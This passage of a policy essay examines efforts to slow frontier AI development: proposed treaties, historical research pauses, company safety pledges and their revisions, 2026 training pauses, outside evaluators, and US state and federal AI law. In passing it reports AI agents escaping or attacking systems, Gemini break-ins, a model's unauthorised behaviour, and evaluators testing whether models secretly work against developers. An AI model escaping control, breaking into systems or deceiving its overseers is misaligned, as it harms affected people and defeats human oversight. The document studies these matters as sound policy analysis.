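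Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is four months because the fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about that time, and a country outside the agreement might do the same.

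A treaty that expires unless its parties agree to extend it is a practical way to begin without first settling what "safe" means. But a government that wanted to resume building could block any extension and wait for the treaty to expire. The MIRI draft has the opposite problem, since either superpower could keep the limit in place after most experts thought it unnecessary.

### Three times that people held back

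In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether the result could spread. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. About 140 of them met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for its grants in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harm didn't appear.

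The Asilomar pause held because it covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field for less than a year, and the scientists could see what would let them restart. The request also came from the people who understood the work best, as it does in AI, where employees of frontier companies wrote "Pacing the Frontier". But the Asilomar scientists were competing mainly for discoveries. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

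The pause on gain-of-function research was less successful. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous or easier to spread. The funding pause affected about 20 existing projects, and officials later exempted roughly half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such proposals one by one.

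This pause had a clear way to end, and federally funded scientists had a strong reason to obey. But it didn't apply to private money or to laboratories abroad, and scientists never settled which experiments counted. The argument returned after Covid-19, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An American pause on AI would not bind laboratories in China either, and "frontier" or "much stronger" is at least as hard to define as "gain of function". Frontier companies also have far more private money than virologists did, so withholding grants would hardly slow them.

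Nuclear arms control is the nearest precedent for an agreement between hostile powers. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived beside one in Utah. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the inspections as proof that rivals can check each other. The two countries signed START, a wider treaty on long-range weapons, in 1991. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, though the end of the Cold War had much to do with that.

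The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and Boris Yeltsin later admitted that the Soviet Union had broken it. Missiles were easier to police because inspectors could count them, and because neither superpower could gain a decisive advantage by hiding a few when each had thousands. Inspectors could count large data centres too, but a single hidden project could matter a great deal if it produced a superintelligence.

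Even the treaties with good inspections did not last. America left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and in 2019 it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of violating it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the successor to START, which has since expired. Both countries acted because their relations or military plans had changed, and neither claimed that the danger had passed. Similar changes could end an AI agreement within a single presidential term.

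The missiles also earned their owners no money. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate from The Information that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Investors would lose heavily if a treaty shut down those data centres, but much less if a pause let existing models keep running. This is probably the hardwired proposal's greatest political advantage.

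## Whether companies keep their safety commitments

Until governments agree on a pause or pass a law like the one Amodei wants, pacing depends on voluntary promises by companies. Frontier developers have made many since 2023. They have delayed models for days or weeks over safety worries, but they have been less willing to keep promises that could have put them behind competitors or exposed their trade secrets.

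### What the scorecards measure

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House about testing their models, protecting them from theft and informing the public. Nine more joined over the next year. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria in the White House's own words, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the criterion. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the points, and the whole team settled the rest.

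The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. These six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on carrying out safety commitments. The other ten companies averaged 41, and Apple came last with 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but companies that made no such models got full marks automatically.

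These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Most of the promises did not require a company to publish anything, so one that guarded its model weights well but didn't say so would score zero. A company can also score higher than its conduct merits. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future promises publish reports on what they did to keep them.

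None of the 30 criteria concerns holding back a dangerous model, but 16 companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 describing the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, by which time 20 companies had signed. The count does not show whether companies would follow their frameworks.

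Outside experts grade companies' plans and disclosures for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its choice of what to grade is not neutral. But even a neutral panel could not tell from documents whether a company would stop if it were expensive to do so.

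### The promise that Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorts models into safety levels inspired by those used in biological laboratories. A level 2 model can describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more usefully than an internet search. A level 3 model could significantly help somebody with basic technical knowledge make one. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous commentary, says Anthropic promised to pause, without exceptions, whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to contain them.

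Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The policy itself was tested in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. He was then closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own models. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

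The policy worked in that case, but the test results favoured the company, so Anthropic never had to decide whether to delay the model further. In May 2025 it treated a model as level 3 for the first time, releasing Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that level required. By then it had missed another of its original promises. In 2023 it had said that by the time it reached level 3, it would define level 4, including the tests that would warn of a level 4 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy then in force described a level 4 model's abilities only in general terms and left out the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up document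 on the same page did.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the promise to pause so that it applies only if Anthropic's leaders decide both that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger has become "material", according to *The pause Anthropic deleted*. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" replaced the company's firm commitments tied to capability thresholds, and regular risk reports became a central part of the policy. Anthropic's stated reason is that one developer pausing while less careful ones carried on "could result in a world that is less safe".

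That could happen, as in Gan's scenario of a less careful follower. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals wouldn't pause. Under the new wording, a company slightly behind the leader would have no duty to pause, however dangerous its model. If several developers copied the rule and each thought another was ahead, none would have to pause. Amodei's November promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible at least doesn't depend on Anthropic being in the lead.

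Anthropic may already face a test of the new policy, which includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has crossed that threshold, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

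Outsiders have reason to check that analysis. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. One problem was a staff survey on how people used the model, which had a small sample and questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Still, the new policy's emphasis on risk reports gave METR an argument to examine and criticise in public.

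### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its own work twice within about two months. By its own account, in August it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported at the time that the pause also covered running those models with tools, which agents need to act on other computers. In the statement it published on 30 November, OpenAI did not give the length of the September pause or a figure for its cost.

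On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Halting the rollout may have been a larger sacrifice than either pause, because OpenAI had already paid to build the model. The halt may not have stopped anyone inside the company from using it.

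Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In the autumn it postponed the general release of some advanced models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The internal delay matters more for pacing because it affects the company's own research.

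Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to make time for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to such projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. The 14-day wait delays only the use of a new model to build its successors.

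Outsiders can confirm very little about whether companies keep these commitments. They can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but not which training runs a company has stopped or whether it moved the same computing power to another project. Hugging Face or a rival would learn no more from OpenAI's announcement than the public would. Someone with an employee's access could check the original schedule for Anthropic's next model and see whether its researchers observe the 14-day wait. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to admit people with that kind of access.

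### How far the embedded evaluators got

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was awkward because it chose a business partner, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies had been running a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the evaluation, which Anthropic pays for. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business.

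METR's access to Anthropic is a better test of the promise. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms followed a dispute. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

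OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
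| Faculty | Anthropic | Tests of models and whether they behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment is still under discussion |
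| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some of what it learns |

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI invited such credible organisations when nobody forced it to, but he says their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits who they may talk to. His most serious objection is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI's announcement describes the programme as meeting the company's obligations under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge.

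Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also see the programme as a retreat from that pledge. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They may hold a grudge, but they saw some of the negotiations. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at OpenAI, auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access that was not even close to what Altman had promised.

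The terms Apollo has published show how such limits would work in practice. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would know that the report was incomplete. This is better than silence, but it gives the company a way to keep an employee's warning out of a report.

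Mowshowitz's criticism applies less to Anthropic. METR's access there is close to what Amodei promised, though only one of its three evaluators has it. The harder problem at Anthropic is how much of the evidence the public can see. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report in 2025, the public version included much of the evidence Anthropic cited. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November 2026 study of the company's speed, which was separate from the embedded evaluation.

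McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the study harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The defence is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any evidence about what makes AI improve faster. Rivals could therefore trust a slowdown only if evaluators they trusted could see the evidence on their behalf.

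### Whether the pace slowed

Companies kept releasing frontier models after Amodei's essay of 12 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Sonnet 5.5 before the end of the month. On 9 November it announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with improvements in coding, reasoning and understanding images, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Google released its four Gemini 4 models in the same period. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra just before the essay. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back a frontier model it had planned to sell that autumn.

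Release dates are a poor measure of the pace of development, because companies may have finished training the models long before. METR's study also covered unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. From October 2025, its models' benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, left out the newest unreleased models.

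METR cautions that these figures may overstate the acceleration, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It puts the real acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even at the lowest estimate, Anthropic was improving its models faster than before in a year when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down.

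The study can't show whether the September calls had any effect. METR finished its work on 29 October, before the training delay began, and a few weeks of slower progress at one company would hardly change a full-year average. Altman had also set a modest goal. According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he wrote on 14 September that progress would stay fast but should be slower than it could otherwise be. A company could meet that goal while improving its models faster than ever, and nobody outside the company can observe how fast it would have gone without the pauses.

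The evidence suggests that some releases slowed and OpenAI's training stopped for a time, but there is no sign yet that the frontier as a whole has slowed. If the Anthropic delay has an effect, it should appear in 2027 as a later successor model or a smaller rise in benchmark scores. If a company only postpones releases, the models it uses internally will get further ahead of those that outsiders can study.

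### Binding when tested, or bending when costly

People who trust the commitments can point to companies that gave up something valuable without waiting for a law. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for longer during a funding round, and OpenAI shelved a finished model. If the commitments were only publicity, it would be hard to explain why OpenAI stopped training its best models while Google continued.

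Sceptics can answer that most of the pauses in the summer and September came after agents had already escaped or attacked someone, when a company would have had to fix its systems anyway. It is also hard for outsiders to check what companies gave up by pausing. In December 2024, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, companies could easily talk themselves into cutting safety work short to keep up with competitors. Apollo now has to assess OpenAI under terms that OpenAI helped to set.

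The sceptics have the better argument about large sacrifices. In the 2026 pauses, the company itself chose when to stop and what would let it resume, and the known delays lasted weeks rather than years. Anthropic's original promise could have required a much longer pause, but Anthropic weakened it before it was tested. It did so openly, which is better than breaking the promise in secret. But a company that can rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep will nearly always appear to have kept its word. Evaluators could correct for this by also judging each major decision against the policy in force a year earlier and asking the company to justify any difference.

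Anthropic's next training run could test both readings. The company has said it will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready in January. It could have METR publish the standard those safeguards must meet before the run begins, along with METR's own judgement of whether they meet it. Without that, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic started in January because the safeguards were ready or because the run was scheduled for then.

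## How each side has shaped law and policy

Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause because no law enforced it. Since 2023, legislators have turned some company promises into legal duties, advocates of a pause have pressed for more, and accelerationists have tried to block or repeal these laws. It is often hard to tell who was responsible for a policy. For example, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT days after the open letter of March 2023, but it did so because of how OpenAI handled personal data, and it let the service return about a month later.

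The best evidence of influence is a law that uses wording from someone's proposal. A statement from an official naming the source of a decision also helps, although politicians often cite experts to support decisions they have already made. Lobbying and campaign records show how hard a group tried, but they are weak evidence of whether it succeeded. Survey experiments can show whether a message changes people's minds, but not whether that leads to a change in the law.

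### From the pause letter to the safety institutes

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the 2023 letter, according to Roussel and colleagues. The clearest official response came in April 2023, when twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, wrote that they found some of the letter alarmist but agreed with its main message. They promised rules for very powerful AI and asked for an international summit. The final Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models, but European governments were already discussing such models before the letter, so the letter may only have led them to act sooner.

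The letter led to questions at congressional hearings. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and had no plans to start in the next six months. That July two of the letter's signers, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified alongside Amodei. Congress passed no law on frontier AI.

Britain held the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A few days earlier, its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023, which called for no restrictions. He said in the same speech that he would not rush to regulate. At the summit, 28 countries agreed to a declaration on AI's risks, Britain and the United States announced safety institutes to test models, and Bengio took charge of an international scientific report. He later chaired one of the groups that drafted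 the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The advocates therefore gained institutions and a role in writing rules.

No government adopted a pause. Governments could set up institutes to test models without stopping anyone's business, but a pause would have required defining the banned systems and catching violators, and the letter didn't explain how to do either. Governments also feared falling behind. Roussel and colleagues recount that when FLI called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Political attitudes to AI safety had already shifted by then. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. Britain and America kept their AI safety institutes but dropped "Safety"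 from the names that year, calling them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How company frameworks became law

The safety frameworks that companies began publishing in 2023 have influenced law more visibly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, which the governor then vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. After it was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

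Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Accelerationists don't usually argue that a bill regulates too few models. The veto message doesn't show that their lobbying influenced him, though it may have, since a governor need not give all his reasons.

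Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in a June 2025 report they recommended that developers disclose more and that outsiders check those disclosures. Wiener revised a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow that advice. Newsom signed it a year after his veto, and his office credited the report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic introduced, including the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities.

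The EU took a similar route. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could do so. The code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to fulfil those duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The table compares the duty to have a safety framework in a company's own policy and in the two sets of rules.

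| | Anthropic's policy | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Anthropic | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | Companies that sign and whose models fall under the extra duties |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public, minus trade secrets and security details | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary |
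| Changing it | Anthropic publishes a new version | The company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | The company updates it and informs the AI Office |
| If the danger is too great | Since February 2026, a pause only if Anthropic leads the race and judges the danger material | No general duty to stop | The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | For breaking the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

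California's law would have made Anthropic explain within a month why it weakened its promise to pause, but would not have stopped it from doing so. The fine for failing to explain is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. The European rules are stricter, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, but companies still judge their own risk against criteria they wrote.

New York's RAISE Act, like California's legislation, lost its duty to stop before the governor signed it but kept its duty to disclose. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53, which she said the law built on. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has adopted the same approach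 in SB 315.

Even the disclosure laws have gaps. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, whereas Google took four months to disclose Gemini's break-ins. But California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that injures nobody might not qualify unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. House Democrats have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, though there is no penalty for ignoring the request.

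Shared numbers help show how one AI measure has influenced another. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump repealed the order, but the same threshold appears in California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It is also in Utah's 2026 bill, HB 286, and the FRONTIER Act, a leading bill in Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Utah bill also had California's 15-day deadline and $500 million revenue line. Its drafters probably did not arrive at all three figures independently.

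### What accelerationists won in Washington

The repeal of Biden's order is the accelerationists' clearest victory. The 2024 Republican platform had promised it, and Trump carried it out on his first day back in office in January 2025. Andreessen had endorsed him the previous summer, citing AI policy as one of his reasons. Sacks then joined the White House and was one of three officials who signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called on the country to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025), but its priorities also included interpretability, safety evaluations and biosecurity, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy.

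The plan proposed taking a state's approach to AI into account when awarding federal money. Trump acted on this idea within five months. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It also required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Accelerationists have done much worse in Congress, where they want *preemption*, a federal law that bars states from making their own rules on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Accelerationists argue that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. Trevor Wagener, chief economist at a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra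 tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on his assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

By that November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). The White House published a framework for a national standard in March 2026, and in June a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a freeze of that length. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,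 2026). None of these attempts has produced a statute, and the privacy group EPIC contends that neither the president nor an agency can override state law without one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The administration can still put pressure on states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. This is strong evidence of influence because the White House named the bill and asked for the result that followed, although other senators may have had their own objections. Fiefia does not seem to have suffered politically. He beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 and plans to reintroduce the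 bill.

In Colorado, Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace the Act, but Colorado's politicians had been arguing about it since they passed it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promise to control and monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his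 ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but its safety rules are voluntary and nobody can enforce them in court. It names no common auditor or test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump issued a binding order for agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

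Supporters of pacing can claim some influence on the Accord's text, since Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators 17 days earlier. But its promise of an outside auditor is much weaker than his proposal, and listed companies already have auditors and board committees for their accounts. The Accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Amodei's plan to limit the pace made no progress in the White House, and Sacks's preference for leaving it to companies prevailed. The companies did agree that the Accord's measures might later become law, which gives Congress a text to start from.

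### What the public wants

In September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. Roughly eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. Opponents of a slowdown who cite competition with China are therefore appealing to a concern that far fewer adults consider highly important.

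YouGov (2026) had already found in May that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, so the September poll doesn't show that the summer's break-ins changed many people's minds. The September figure was lower, but the two pollsters asked slightly different questions, so it doesn't show that concern fell either.

Saying that AI is moving too fast commits nobody to a pause. Other questions come closer to policy:

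- The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" on regulation. Sixty-five per cent chose "too little", including majorities of both parties.
- In 2023 about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause, as Roussel and colleagues report.
- In a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. FLI, which campaigns for exactly that, published the survey, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll found much the same.

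Respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up. A better question would include the possible drawbacks of a delay, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China, and focus on a specific measure like Amodei's waiting period.

Some critics of the 2023 letter worried that talk of extinction would distract people from harm AI was already doing, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in America and Britain, they showed different groups headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

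That is good evidence about voters' attention in the short run, but it doesn't settle whether legislators, who have less time and fewer bills to pass, neglect one danger for the other. A poll from autumn 2026 fits the experiments. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 per cent of Americans see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33 per cent see a high risk of human extinction. Hacking and job losses still rank above extinction after three years of warnings from scientists and chief executives.

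### The money and the midterms

Two political networks fought over AI in the elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wants a single national framework with light regulation, and its donors include Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its non-profit affiliate urged Congress to adopt the White House's preemption framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. Public First wants stricter oversight. Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political committee, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

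| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Result of the Bores primary | He lost | He lost |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won without help. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a WIRED report that most of those in competitive races lost. The super PAC network spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that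 the network planned from the start to run advertisements on popular subjects such as immigration, without necessarily mentioning AI, so voters' approval of those advertisements is little evidence that they supported faster AI development.

Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. But Public First spent nearly twice as much on the same race, so money alone can't explain the result. The victory also drew such strong objections from OpenAI's employees that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor later said he would give no more.

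Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. These two will probably matter more to frontier AI than their share of the vote suggests, because they already know how to write such laws. Anthropic paid for much of a campaign that helped send Wiener to Congress, where he can work on the kind of federal law its chief executive has proposed. People who suspect regulatory capture will find that troubling, though Wiener was writing AI bills long before Public First existed.

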